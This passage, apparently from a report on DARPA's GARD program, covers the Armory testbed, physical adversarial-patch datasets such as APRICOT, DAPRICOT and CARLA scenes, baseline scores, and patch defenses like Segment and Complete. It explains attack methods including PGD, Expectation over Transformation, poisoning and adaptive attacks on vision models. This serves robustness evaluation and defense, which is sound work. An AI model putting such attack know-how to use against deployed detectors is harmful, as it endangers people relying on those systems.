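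Poisoning scenarios follow a different order. Armory adds the attacker's examples to the training data, may apply a defense that filters them out, trains the model, and then tests it. Its reference filters include a perfect filter, which removes every poisoned example and nothing else, and a random filter, which removes examples at random. A useful defense should do better than the random filter, and its results can also be compared with the perfect filter's.

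A tester whose mission doesn't match any of the supplied scenarios can write a new scenario, changing only the parts of the base program that differ. A program office could use this method to put its own sensor data and threat model into Armory, but it would need someone who knows the mission and can write Python.

When a model's final answer isn't enough to explain why a defense failed, a user can place a probe, a line of code that captures a value inside the model. A meter calculates something from the captured values, and a writer saves the result. Armory's hub passes the data between them.

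For example, to test a defense that smooths an image before classifying it, the user puts a probe after the smoothing step and a meter that compares the smoothed original with the smoothed attack image. If the attacker changed pixels by up to 0.03 and the largest remaining difference is 0.01, the smoothing has removed most of the change. If the model still gives a wrong answer, the remaining change was enough to cause the error.

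PGD complicates this measurement because it runs the model at every step, which triggers the probe each time. Armory labels each captured value with the stage of the evaluation, so the meter can ignore values from the attack's intermediate steps and use only those from the final image. If a probe name is misspelled, the meter records nothing, and the user gets a warning only at the end of the run.

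A user can attach a probe to a PyTorch model without editing the model's code. This would help a test organization examine a contractor's model if the contractor had supplied the model itself, not just a service that returns answers.

### What stays the same when someone repeats a test

Attacks and defenses are interchangeable in Armory because each must follow ART's standard form, according to Armory's overview. An evaluator can swap defenses by editing the defense section of the configuration file, leaving the data, model and attack unchanged. A copy of the code on uithub, a site that displays software repositories as text, contains many pairs of configuration files, one with a defense and one without.

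Armory's scenarios also supply each dataset to the model in a fixed format that users can't change, so any further processing has to happen inside the model. Otherwise the same attack limit could mean different things. A limit of 0.03 allows a change of almost 8 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but only a small fraction of a level if they run from 0 to 255. The repository also includes checksums, short codes used to check whether a downloaded dataset file differs from the original.

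The software versions are just as important. Armory's container guide, *Docker*, describes a separate set of images for each release. The results file records the Armory version, and since version 0.16 a modified copy of Armory also carries a code identifying the exact state of its source. Each release also works with a particular version of ART. For example, Armory 0.15.3 used ART 1.10.3, and Armory 0.19.0 used ART 1.16.

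Results can also vary because of random numbers, which can determine where PGD begins, which training examples an attacker poisons, and what weights a model has before training. A seed makes a program produce the same sequence of random numbers each time. Armory's poisoning scenarios set one when they load, and users can add code to control the seeds in any scenario. Even with the same seed, results can differ slightly between runs on graphics processors, which don't always add numbers in the same order.

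With the configuration file, the container and the seed, a team can repeat its own test almost exactly, and another team can reproduce it without rebuilding the defense from a paper. This was an improvement on 2018, when most of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues studied lacked complete source code.

Armory could run without Docker on Linux, but users then had to install the right software versions themselves. The developers also built each release on a shared base image that they updated separately. They warn in their instructions that a faulty update to this image could break container builds for every Armory user.

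Armory's developers withdrew version 0.15.2 because of a build error and told users to install 0.15.3, according to *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*, part of Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software. But Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* includes results from version 0.15.2. The build error may not have affected those scores, but anyone trying to reproduce them exactly would need the withdrawn version.

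Version 0.15.3 also corrected a poisoning scenario called Witches' Brew, in which the attacker alters training images so that the trained model misclassifies a few chosen test images. The attack uses a trained model to compute the changes, but Armory had been giving it an untrained one. Two laboratories running the faulty version could have got matching scores that reflected a badly weakened attack. Later releases fixed errors in another poisoning attack and in some of the metrics, so an old score is hard to interpret without its version number.

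### What the evaluator still has to decide

Armory runs the attack the evaluator chooses, and that choice can greatly change the result. One of its tasks places a patch in each overhead scene from CARLA, a driving simulator. On 20 images, an undefended detector scored 0.65 mAP without an attack. Robust DPatch reduced that to 0.43 in up to 2,000 steps, while Adversarial Patch reduced it to 0.05 in up to 1,000. An evaluator who ran only Robust DPatch would have concluded that the detector kept about two-thirds of its mAP under attack.

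The number of steps can matter just as much. In a speech recognition test of 320 recordings, Armory used an attack designed to make the model transcribe a chosen phrase while keeping the changes to the audio hard to hear. Armory apparently compared the transcripts with the attacker's phrase, so a lower word error rate (roughly the share of words that differ) means a more successful attack. The rate was 0.63 when the first stage of the attack ran for 100 steps, 0.20 for 200 and 0.11 for 400. Stopping at 100 steps would have made the model look much harder to control than it was.

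The practical remedy is to try several attacks over a range of settings and report the most damaging result. Armory's sweep feature repeats an attack at different strengths, but someone still has to choose the range. Cinà and colleagues found a large gap between ART's version of APGD and another library's, so the choice of library matters too.

An evaluator must also decide whether to tailor the attack to the defense. In an early Armory test, the model sorted overhead photographs into 45 kinds of scene, such as airports and forests, with 93% accuracy. Adding the same pattern to every image cut its accuracy to 6%, and JPEG compression raised it to 40%. JPEG compression's DFOM would be 34/87, or 0.39, above GARD's first-phase target of 0.3. But the evaluators had created the pattern using the undefended model and made no attempt to get around the compression.

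A better-informed attacker would need a gradient that passes through the compression. JPEG doesn't supply a useful one because it rounds numbers, and a small change to a pixel usually leaves a rounded number unchanged. Before GARD began, Shin and Song (2017) solved this problem in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* by replacing JPEG with an approximation that has a gradient. Their attack images still worked after compression, and the attack succeeded up to 691 times as often as the ordinary one.

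Armory's baseline tables have no results for defenses against some of the strongest attacks. For the detector that uses only color images, the CARLA table has results for JPEG compression against Robust DPatch but none against Adversarial Patch. According to a note under the table, the defense "is not implemented in PyTorch and so is not fully differentiable". Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*, which covers software that follows pedestrians through a video, has the same omission for the same reason.

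For the overhead images, the published results for JPEG compression include the attack that reduced the undefended detector's score to 0.43 but omit the stronger one, which reduced it to 0.05. Even against the weaker attack, the detector scored only 0.40 on compressed images. The repository's configuration files follow the same pattern in the fifth, sixth and seventh evaluation rounds. The published results are Armory's reference results for a simple defense, and GARD's Government Evaluator may have separately tested that defense against the stronger attack.

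Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* similarly omits some results for MP3 compression because the attack and the defense were incompatible. ART's common form lets an evaluator put any two components in the same configuration file, but it doesn't ensure that they work together or that an attack that runs gets a useful gradient.

Evaluators could have done more with the tools available. The repository includes tutorials on adaptive attacks, and one of them has separate files for the model used to create the attack and the model under evaluation. A tester can therefore build the attack on a stand-in with a smooth version of the defense and then try it on the real model, though someone still has to work out the right stand-in for each new defense.

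### The public release in December 2021

On December 21, 2021, DARPA announced the public release of Armory and ART, together with APRICOT, a dataset of photographs containing printed adversarial patches, and Google Research exercises for practicing on defenses known to be broken. Draper's comparison with cryptography was the main argument for making everything public. DARPA hoped outside scrutiny would improve defenses in machine learning, where researchers often believed a defense worked generally and then saw it fail against a slightly different attack.

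The comparison is sound up to a point, but publication only helps if skilled people spend time on the attack. A small group did most of the development on Armory itself. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed* lists 2,030 changes from 27 contributors, with 72% made by the five most active accounts. It lists no other software packages that depend on Armory. These figures suggest that it never became common to build other software on Armory, but they don't show how many people used it to attack a defense, since users don't have to contribute code or publish what they find.

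DARPA intended the two tools for different users. In the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6*, a podcast interview, Draper explained that ART was for developers building AI systems and Armory was for people testing them, including systems bought from somebody else. He didn't expect any defense to work forever. He hoped developers would all use ART's interface, so that when a new attack appeared, someone could write a defense and everyone else could install it quickly.

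That plan suits a developer better than an acquisition tester. A developer can install a new defense and carry on, but the new defense changes the system, so the tester's earlier robustness score may no longer apply. Armory would make it easier to rerun the old tests, but the tester would still have to look for an attack on the new defense.

### The end of the original testbed, and ART in 2026

Armory's releases followed GARD's evaluations. The developers labeled version 0.18.1 for the seventh evaluation and version 0.19.0, in October 2023, for the eighth. DARPA had planned two evaluations a year for four years, or eight in total.

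The last release of the original testbed, version 0.19.2, came out between October 2023 and January 19, 2024, the date of the repository's last change according to Ecosyste.ms. It fixed a single fault in the poisoning scenarios, where Armory used an old name for a data type that newer versions of NumPy no longer recognized. Version 0.19.1 had fixed the same fault elsewhere. Unmaintained software tends to stop working in this way, and the old containers are the best protection for anyone who wants to repeat a GARD test.

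In May 2026, the newest version of the original Armory testbed on PyPI was still 0.19.2. According to a notice there, the testbed, renamed GARD-Armory, is reserved for teams in the GARD program, and everyone else should use a rewritten version called armory-library.

ART was still receiving updates almost two years after the original Armory repository stopped receiving them. OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, a June 2026 listing of code for research papers, rates ART ready to run and dates its last update to 180 days earlier, or about December 2025. The rating is based on signs of maintenance, such as automated tests and a list of required software, not on the quality of the attacks. Anyone who repeats a GARD evaluation with Armory 0.19.2 gets the 2023 version of ART, which is right for checking an old score but leaves out any attacks and corrections added since.

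## Physical-attack datasets and baseline results, 2020 to 2023

Physical attacks are harder to reproduce than digital ones because a configuration file and a container can't control the printer, lighting and camera that affect how a printed patch looks to a model. Two teams that photograph the same patch at different times give their models different inputs. DARPA asked for at least one physical evaluation in each phase of GARD. MITRE, Intel and Armory's developers supplied photographs of printed patches, scenes with green panels where a tester can insert new patches, and scenes from the CARLA driving simulator. Each new kind of data made attacks easier to recompute and repeat, but made the test less like using a real camera.

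### From the printer to the camera

Printing alone can weaken an attack. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that, on average, 99.34% of a patch's pixels differed between the digital and printed versions. Pixel values also shifted over short periods, even in controlled conditions. Object detectors in the same study had an average confidence of 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch and 0.90 with a printed one, so the patch lost more than three-quarters of its effect when it was printed and photographed.

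A patch fills fewer pixels when it is farther away, and an oblique angle compresses its pattern. Shadows and curved surfaces also change how the pattern looks. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks vs The Sim-to-Real Gap*, a researcher at Two Six Technologies, which built Armory, describes trying to hide a person from a detector with small squares of colored duct tape. The design worked in simulation, where the tape always faced the camera and was never in shadow. It failed on a real person because the tape followed the curves of the body. Stiffer pieces of cardboard also failed, because they would not stay facing the camera.

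Attackers try to prepare for such changes with a method called Expectation over Transformation, which optimizes a patch over many simulated views:

p̂ = arg minₚ E[ L( f( t(x, p) ), y′ ) ]

Here p is the patch, x is a background image, and t is a random change in the patch's position, size or rotation. The detector is f, y′ is the object the attacker wants it to report, and L is the detector's error measured against y′. E is the average over many backgrounds and changes, and the attacker looks for the patch with the lowest average error. The patch may still fail under a change the attacker did not simulate.

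### APRICOT: photographs of printed patches

MITRE collected the first public set of photographs of adversarial patches in ordinary surroundings. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) describes 1,011 photographs of 60 patches. Twenty volunteers took the photographs with cell phones in the summer of 2019. Each volunteer received three patches and photographed them in at least five public places, from varying distances and angles.

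The patches were meant to make an object detector report an object that was not there. They were 10 inches across, and a typical one filled about 2% of the picture. The team made a round and a square patch for each of ten objects, including an apple, a cat and a suitcase. It made a separate set for each of three detectors, Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet, all trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. On a road, a patch that a car's detector mistook for another vehicle could cause sudden braking.

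Braunegg and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the detector reported an object with confidence above 0.30 in a box that overlapped the patch. They discarded boxes more than twice the patch's size because these might have belonged to something behind the patch, such as a bench. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of photographs in which the detector reported the attacker's chosen object, and the second is the share in which it reported any object.

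| Patch made for | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (344 photographs) | 17% / 43% | 0% / 15% | 5% / 34% |
| SSD (331) | 14% / 39% | 6% / 20% | 4% / 30% |
| RetinaNet (336) | 1% / 33% | 0% / 15% | 3% / 29% |

The diagonal cells show white-box results, and the other cells show results for transfer attacks. White-box access helped against Faster R-CNN and SSD, but patches made for those two detectors fooled RetinaNet slightly more often than patches made for RetinaNet did. Getting a detector to report any object was much easier than getting it to report a particular one. Some of those errors may have had little to do with the attack, since the detectors often labeled the square patches as kites, which Braunegg and colleagues suspect was due to the patches' bright colors.

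When the team pasted the same patches into COCO images digitally, white-box attacks produced the chosen object 23% to 50% of the time. Printed patches succeeded less often, but the pasted patches were also much larger, filling 5% to 25% of the picture. Among patches that filled less than 10%, those made for Faster R-CNN produced the chosen object on that detector in 7% of the pasted images and 15% of the photographs. They produced an object of any kind in 80% of the pasted images and 41% of the photographs. Size therefore explains much of the drop in targeted attacks, while printing and photography appear to have halved the overall error rate.

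The team also trained a detector to find the patches, using images with patches pasted in. Under a lenient rule for how closely a predicted box had to match the patch, it found 98% of the photographed patches, with an average precision of 0.94. Under COCO's stricter default rule, the figures were 76% and 0.69. A version trained only on squares and circles of random noise did almost as well, at 98% and 0.94 under the lenient rule and 71% and 0.64 under the stricter one. Both versions had apparently learned to detect bright, busy texture rather than anything specific to an attack, and Braunegg and colleagues warn that an attacker could probably evade them with more natural colors.

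Other methods needed no examples of attacks. One ran the detector repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged outputs that varied between runs. Another used a network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary images, and flagged areas that the network rebuilt badly. These included the patches but also foliage, which caused false alarms.

Armory's developers added APRICOT to the testbed with a Faster R-CNN baseline. They used mAP to score the detector's predictions of the objects the attacker wanted it to report, so a lower score is better for the defender. They reported that JPEG compression reduced that score from 5.70% to 4.59% but also reduced the score on real objects from 8.76% to 7.83%.

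Every laboratory can download these photographs and repeat the same test, but they can't support an adaptive attack. Suppose a team adds a step to Faster R-CNN that blurs bright textures. An attacker who knew about the step would compute a new patch that survives blurring, but the photographs contain only the patches from 2019. To test the defense properly, someone would have to print the new patch and send volunteers out to photograph it, then do the same for the next defense. A high score on APRICOT may therefore mean only that the defense changed the model enough to disrupt old patches.

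### Green screens and simulated scenes

Dynamic APRICOT, or DAPRICOT, replaces the printed patch with a blank green panel. Its images include data on how the lighting in each scene affects colors. During an attack, the software computes a patch for the model under test, adjusts its colors to match the scene, and fits it to the panel. A tester can therefore compute a new patch for every defense while using the same scenes.

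Armory's *Adversarial Datasets* describes 15 scenes, each with panels of three shapes seen from three distances, three heights and three camera angles, for a total of 1,215 images. It groups the images in threes, so that each example shows the same panel from three angles, with 81 examples for development and 324 for testing.

*Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) reports that DAPRICOT used CARLA with custom-made objects. The GARD-funded team from Intel and MITRE found that DAPRICOT's inserted patches still looked artificial and that its method could not wrap a pattern around a solid object. A patch pasted straight onto an image looks even more artificial. In one of the team's examples, it stays bright although the pavement around it is in shadow.

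One tool places the adversarial patch in the simulated world, so CARLA draws it with the same shadows, reflections and weather as everything else. A configuration file sets the weather, traffic, cameras and random seed, so another laboratory can regenerate the scene or change one condition at a time. Researchers can share the configuration file instead of a large archive of images.

Liu, Singh and colleagues used simulation to test a defense that removes a video's background, including the patch. The defense worked with a fixed camera but largely failed when they made the simulated camera move slightly. Repeating that experiment outdoors would have meant filming the whole scene again under nearly identical conditions. They also found that a patch optimized on ten tracking videos worked better than one optimized on a single video, so simulation can improve attacks as well as defenses.

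Attacks such as PGD need a gradient from the finished image back to the pattern on an object, and the CARLA simulator doesn't supply one. Armory's CARLA datasets therefore kept the green panels and lighting data so that the attack could insert the patch with a simpler approximation that does have a gradient.

The datasets are also small. An early version had 31 street images for development and 30 for testing, with panels that covered no more than 1% of each test image. In Armory's results for that version, a patch cut the detector's mAP by more than half, from 0.43 to 0.19 on the ten images with the smallest panels and from 0.38 to 0.17 on the ten with the largest.

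### Armory's baseline scores

For DAPRICOT, Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* gives target success, the rate at which the detector reports the attacker's chosen object at the patch. Masked PGD succeeded 99% of the time and Robust DPatch 56%. With JPEG compression, Masked PGD stayed at 99% and Robust DPatch rose to 61%, a difference that could easily be chance on 100 tests. The sample is also unclear, because the table lists 100 tests for each of three patch sizes, more than the development set contains whether one counts examples or images.

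The best printed patches in APRICOT made the detector report the attacker's chosen object 17% of the time, but they had to work in any location and for any photographer. An attacker using DAPRICOT can fit a patch to the test scene and never has to print it, so DAPRICOT's 99% success rate does not show that patches had become six times as effective.

The CARLA scenarios use a different measure for each task. Detection scores are in mAP, as in the xView results. For tracking one pedestrian through a video, Armory reports overlap, the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover. For tracking several pedestrians, it reports HOTA, which combines detection accuracy (whether the boxes match the people) with association accuracy (whether the software keeps each person's identity from frame to frame). All three measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

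The baseline defense in the table is JPEG compression, except for the single-pedestrian videos, which use video compression.

| Task and sample | Attack | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street objects, 20 images | Robust DPatch | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Street objects with depth data, 20 images | Adversarial Patch | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
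| Overhead objects, 20 development images | Robust DPatch | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Overhead objects, 25 "hallucination" images | Robust DPatch | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Several pedestrians, 20 videos | Robust DPatch | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Several pedestrians, 20 videos | Adversarial Patch | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.32 | none published |
| One pedestrian, 20 development videos | Adversarial texture | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
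| One pedestrian, 20 test videos | Adversarial texture | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The single-pedestrian results come from Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation*. A box of the right size that is off to one side by 29% of its width has an overlap of 0.55. An overlap of 0.14 means it is off by 75%, so under attack the tracker had mostly lost the pedestrian.

In scenes with several pedestrians, the stronger patch cut HOTA from 0.55 to 0.32. Armory also reports the two components of the score. Detection accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.18, while association accuracy fell only from 0.62 to 0.57. The patch mainly interfered with finding people, and the software was still fairly good at telling apart those it found.

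It can also be unclear from mAP what kind of error an attack caused. On the overhead images that Armory labels "hallucination", Robust DPatch cut mAP from 0.74 to 0.32, but the share of real objects that the detector correctly identified fell only from 80% to 78%. The number of false objects per image rose from 3.6 to 30.3. An operator looking for vehicles would still have seen most of them, but among dozens of false boxes. On another 25 images, which Armory labels "disappearance", the same attack with the same settings reduced mAP only from 0.74 to 0.63. With so few scenes, the results can depend as much on which scenes are used as on the attack.

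The Adversarial Patch attack was far stronger. On the hallucination images, it reduced mAP to zero. The detector reported exactly 100 false objects in every image and no real ones, which suggests that false boxes had filled its output limit. Armory lists 500 steps for this attack, half as many as in the earlier overhead results, but with a much larger step size and a different optimizer. On the 20 development images, the attack reduced mAP to 0.01, compared with 0.05 for the earlier version. The detector's clean score had also changed, from 0.65 to 0.78, so the attack settings may not explain the whole difference.

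Adding depth data raised the street detector's mAP under the Adversarial Patch attack from 0.38 with color alone to 0.50. The attack settings have a depth limit of 3 meters, apparently the largest change the attacker may make to the depth readings. A flat sheet of paper couldn't normally make a sensor misjudge distance by that much, so a printed patch might degrade the detector with depth data less than the simulated patch did.

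In three of the table's rows, compression lowered the score both with and without an attack. In the other rows it raised the score under attack, but often lowered the score on clean inputs by a lot. If a defense lowers the clean score by c points and raises the attacked score by s points, it improves the average only when more than c / (c + s) of all inputs are attacked. On the hallucination images, compression lowered the clean score by 13 points and raised the attacked score by 9, so more than 59% of the images would have to be attacked. The threshold is 78% for the single-pedestrian test videos and about one in eight for the street detector with depth data.

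A military user might still accept a large loss in ordinary tracking performance if one successful attack could be disastrous. But the development and test videos give conflicting results on whether video compression hurts ordinary tracking, and 20 videos are too few to settle the question. The numbers are useful for checking that another laboratory has set up the same test correctly, but they are very weak estimates of how a fielded detector would perform.

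### A desert test and a road-sign benchmark

Researchers at RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested adversarial patches outdoors for *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang et al., 2022). They drove a Jeep around a property in the California desert while a drone filmed it, mostly from 400 feet. They made the patches with ART's Robust DPatch, one of the attacks in Armory's baselines. All four target models were versions of Faster R-CNN, three of them with extra training on overhead images.

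The digital attacks worked. For the model trained on aerial photographs of cars, a large patch cut mAP from 0.45 to zero. A random pattern covering the same area reduced it only to 0.27, so most of the drop came from the patch's adversarial pattern rather than from hiding part of the image.

The team then printed patches, including some that were 4 feet square, and attached them to the Jeep or laid them along its route. In 22 videos, they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

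They looked for a simple mistake. Close-up cell-phone photographs of the printed patches did make the models report false objects, and so did patches pasted digitally into the desert images. The main suspected cause was scale. In the satellite images used to make one set of patches, each pixel covered 30 centimeters of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represented a square 48 meters wide. The printed patch was about 1.2 meters wide, one-fortieth of that width. In a digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size was enough to stop it working.

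Hartnett and colleagues concluded that patches were not an immediate threat to overhead detection, and that simple camouflage might serve an attacker better. The evidence for the first conclusion is limited. They used Expectation over Transformation for only one patch, which they trained on random changes of size and which did no better than the others. They also tested only one attack algorithm and judged much of the footage by eye. A better-prepared attacker might have succeeded. Still, these were capable researchers using the same library as GARD, and their excellent digital scores did not predict that the printed patches would fail.

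A benchmark of road signs allowed a much larger comparison. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, in *REAP*, took 14,651 signs from real street photographs and worked out how a patch on each would look from the camera's position and in the same light. Their lighting adjustment is simple:

P′ = αP + β

P is a pixel value in the original patch and P′ is its value in the scene. The team estimated the contrast α and brightness β from the dark and light parts of the real sign. If those parts have values of 0.1 and 0.5 on a sign in shadow, β is 0.1 and α is 0.4. Two patch pixels that differ by 0.5 in the file then differ by only 0.2 in the photograph, so the pattern loses more than half its contrast.

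The team compared its benchmark with the common shortcut of putting a patch on a clean drawing of a sign and pasting the sign onto random backgrounds. The table gives the share of signs Faster R-CNN detected without a patch that it missed or mislabeled with one.

| Patch | Undefended, drawn signs | Undefended, real signs | Adversarially trained, drawn signs | Adversarially trained, real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
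| 10×10 inches | 73% | 39% | 44% | 5% |
| 10×20 inches | 88% | 56% | 77% | 24% |
| Two of 10×20 inches | 100% | 82% | 99% | 54% |

The simple test exaggerated every attack. A tester could not apply a fixed correction, because Hingun and colleagues found no clear relationship between the two sets of results across different types of sign. Success on drawn signs did not reliably predict which real signs were most vulnerable. Lighting mattered more than perspective. When they left out the lighting adjustment, the attacks reduced mAP by a further 15 to 17 points on two of the detectors.

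The patches in the benchmark are still digital. To choose the rendering method, the team photographed 11 real signs in four settings, with and without a patch, and measured how closely the rendered patches matched the real ones in position and color. These measurements do not show that a detector would react the same way to rendered and real patches.

### Newer evidence on simulated and printed patches

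In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) compared more directly how the detectors and classifiers reacted. They photographed a real place from many positions, reconstructed it in 3D, and attached a patch to an object in the reconstruction. They could then move a virtual camera around the patch and record where the attack worked.

In seven real scenes, the attack's overall success rate in the reconstruction showed 99.30% agreement with the rate in matching photographs of printed patches, compared with 93.54% for patches pasted onto flat images. The second figure is an average over many views, but from close range and a sharp angle, pasted patches had high predicted success rates while the printed ones almost never worked. A pasted patch keeps too much of its pattern visible when the camera moves to one side.

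Yuan and Zhang then tested patches in 59 reconstructed scenes of objects and 28 of roads. An attack that worked from its original viewpoint often failed outside a narrow range of angles and distances, so a single success rate is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports where the camera was. The method covers only flat patches in mostly still scenes, and it was checked against reality in only seven scenes. It also keeps the patch fixed, so a tester would have to compute a new patch for each defense outside the method.

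*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports high success rates for patches after printing and after placement in real scenes, so the desert result isn't representative of all physical attacks. Distance, patch size and how carefully the patch was designed probably explain much of the disagreement, but the studies differ in too many ways to separate these causes by comparing headline scores.

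*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) notes that most real-world tests of patches are small and qualitative. To make physical tests easier to repeat, the researchers displayed patches on screens, where they could set the position, size and angle exactly, and used cardboard cut-outs in place of people. A tester can load a new patch in seconds when the defense changes, and the image still passes through a real camera. The method doesn't reproduce printed patches, because screens emit light rather than reflecting it as paper does.

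Intel's *Security in AI* presents GARD's simulation tools as a way for developers to evaluate robustness before deployment. The tools are well suited to finding weaknesses because a tester can try thousands of patches and conditions that would be too expensive to stage outdoors. Estimating how often an enemy's patch would work on a fielded system is harder. A test organization would have to print the most damaging patches and photograph them with the system's own camera, at the distances and angles expected in use.

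## Defenses developed under GARD and how they held up, 2020 to 2024

GARD paid several teams to write defenses, including one that Intel led with Georgia Tech. Liu and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland wrote Segment and Complete (SAC), the GARD-funded patch defense whose xView results appeared earlier.

Intel's team worked on coherence, the idea that a real scene fits together in ways an attacker's pattern may not. In the first phase it planned to check images and videos for spatial, temporal and semantic coherence. If a detector reports a truck in one video frame, nothing in the next and a truck again in the third, the second result is probably wrong, and a defense can use the neighboring frames to correct it. To get past this check, an attacker has to fool the detector in the same way in every frame. A patch stuck to a wall could do that, because it stays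 in place as the camera moves. Intel's announcement, made at the start of the work, has no test results, whereas Liu and colleagues published theirs in detail.

### How Segment and Complete removes a patch

SAC alters the image before it reaches the detector, so the detector does not need retraining. A neural network called a segmenter marks the pixels it classifies as part of a patch. Shape completion then extends the marked area to whole squares, which SAC blacks out. Blacking them out loses little information because the patch already hid what was underneath. It can also restore detections elsewhere in the image, since detectors use an object's surroundings to identify it, so a patch can disrupt detection of objects it does not cover.

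The team first trained the segmenter on 55,000 images containing patches that fooled the detector. Then it attacked the segmenter itself, searching for patches the segmenter would fail to mark, and trained the segmenter on those too. No person had to label the images, because a program had placed the patches and their locations were already known.

Shape completion comes with a mathematical guarantee. For a square patch with sides of s pixels:

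If d(M̂, M) / s² ≤ γ, the completed mask covers the whole patch.

M is the set of pixels in the true patch, M̂ is the set the segmenter marked, and d is the number of pixels in only one of the two sets. The tolerance γ is the largest error allowed, as a share of the patch's area. SAC blacks out every square of the right size that differs from the marked pixels by no more than the tolerance. If the segmenter's error is within that tolerance, the true patch must be one of those squares.

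Suppose the patch is 3 pixels by 3, and the segmenter marks seven of its nine pixels, missing the top two in the left column. With γ at one-third, a square may differ from the marked pixels by up to three pixels. The true square differs by two, so SAC blacks it out. The square one column to the right includes three unmarked pixels and leaves out one marked pixel, so it differs by four and SAC rejects it. If γ were one-half, SAC would accept both squares and black out three pixels of ordinary image along with the patch. A higher γ lets SAC cover the patch even when the segmenter makes more errors, but it also hides more of the scene.

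SAC starts with a low γ and raises it until some square qualifies. If none qualifies at the maximum γ, SAC treats the image as having no patch. It also tries several patch sizes, because the defender rarely knows the patch's real size.

The guarantee covers only the second step. It does not limit the errors an attacker can cause in the segmenter's output or ensure that the detector finds the right objects once the patch is removed.

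### The developers' own tests

Liu and colleagues tested SAC on COCO and xView, with 1,000 images and a Faster R-CNN detector for each. For every image, they computed a new patch with 200 steps of PGD and put it in a random position.

They also ran an adaptive attack on the whole system, including the segmenter. The segmenter makes a yes-or-no decision about each pixel, which has no useful gradient, so they skipped that step when tracing the detector's error back to the patch. They tried other ways around it and reported the most damaging one. The table shows the detector's mAP, on a scale of 0 to 100, as they added each part of the defense.

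| Defense under adaptive attack | COCO, 100×100 patch | xView, 100×100 patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Segmenter trained on ready-made patches | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| Segmenter also trained on attacks against itself | 40.5 | 15.4 |
| Complete SAC | 44.0 | 22.1 |
| No attack, with complete SAC | 49.0 | 27.2 |

On COCO, most of the gain came from training the segmenter against attacks on itself, but shape completion contributed more on xView. SAC left the scores on unaltered images unchanged, while adversarial training lowered the COCO score from 49.0 to 40.2.

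The adaptive attack reduced SAC's score on COCO only from 45.0 to 44.0. With a patch of the same size, an attack that took JPEG compression into account reduced that defense's score from 37.2 to 18.0. This evaluation was much more serious than most of the 2018 defenses had received, though the people who built the defense also designed the attack.

They also tested SAC on real photographs, training the segmenter on 54 of the APRICOT patches and testing it on photographs of the other six. SAC reduced the number of photographs in which the detector reported the attacker's chosen object from 11 to 3, out of only 138 (7.97% to 2.17%). As in any test on APRICOT, nobody had designed the patches to get past the defense.

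### What later attacks did to SAC

*Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) presents patches that a generative model made to look like ordinary pictures, such as a cat or a dog. They defeated SAC, possibly because its segmenter had learned to recognize patches only from noisy patterns.

Two years later, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defenses against 13 kinds of patch attack on pedestrian detection. The table shows the detectors' average precision in finding people, from 0 to 100, before and after SAC was added. The overlap is the area both marked as patch and actually patch, divided by the area that is either.

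| Attack | Look of the patch | No defense | With SAC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | Artificial | 33.9 | 52.4 | 20.9% |
| T-SEA | Artificial | 36.6 | 48.8 | 21.2% |
| TC-EGA | Artificial | 44.4 | 58.8 | 31.8% |
| GNAP | Natural | 73.5 | 73.5 | 0.07% |
| DM-NAP | Natural | 71.2 | 71.4 | 1.3% |

DM-NAP is the method from *Diffusion to Confusion*. SAC found almost nothing of the natural-looking patches, so it did little to counter them. But those patches were also much weaker than the artificial ones, since undefended detectors still scored above 70 against them. An attacker facing SAC in this test would have done better with an artificial patch, which left the detectors at 49 to 59 even with SAC running.

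Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural and artificial patches, and concluded that the problem was the range of patches used to train a defense. They retrained SAC on a broader collection and tested it on two kinds of patch not in that collection. Its score rose from 4.2 to 71.3 against one and from 34.3 to 64.5 against the other, which is strong evidence that narrow training data caused much of SAC's weakness. Because the tests used ready-made patches, they show less about how the retrained version would perform against an attacker who studies it.

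When Zheng and colleagues designed attacks around each defense, they found SAC easy to bypass. This is hard to reconcile with the one-point loss on COCO in 2021. Liu and colleagues had computed a separate patch for each image, while Zheng and colleagues used universal patches, each of which has to work on many images. Other things being equal, separate patches should do at least as much damage as universal ones. The studies used different detectors and objects, and put their patches in different places, which may explain the difference. If these factors don't explain it, the 2021 attack most likely failed to find patches that would have worked.

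PAD, which relies on a large general-purpose segmentation model, resisted adaptive attack best in the 2025 comparison. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of getting useful gradients through that model. In 2018, obfuscated gradients similarly made defenses look robust until new attacks broke them, so PAD's score may also fall if somebody finds a better attack. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, too slow for most live video. SAC was the fastest of the nine defenses timed.

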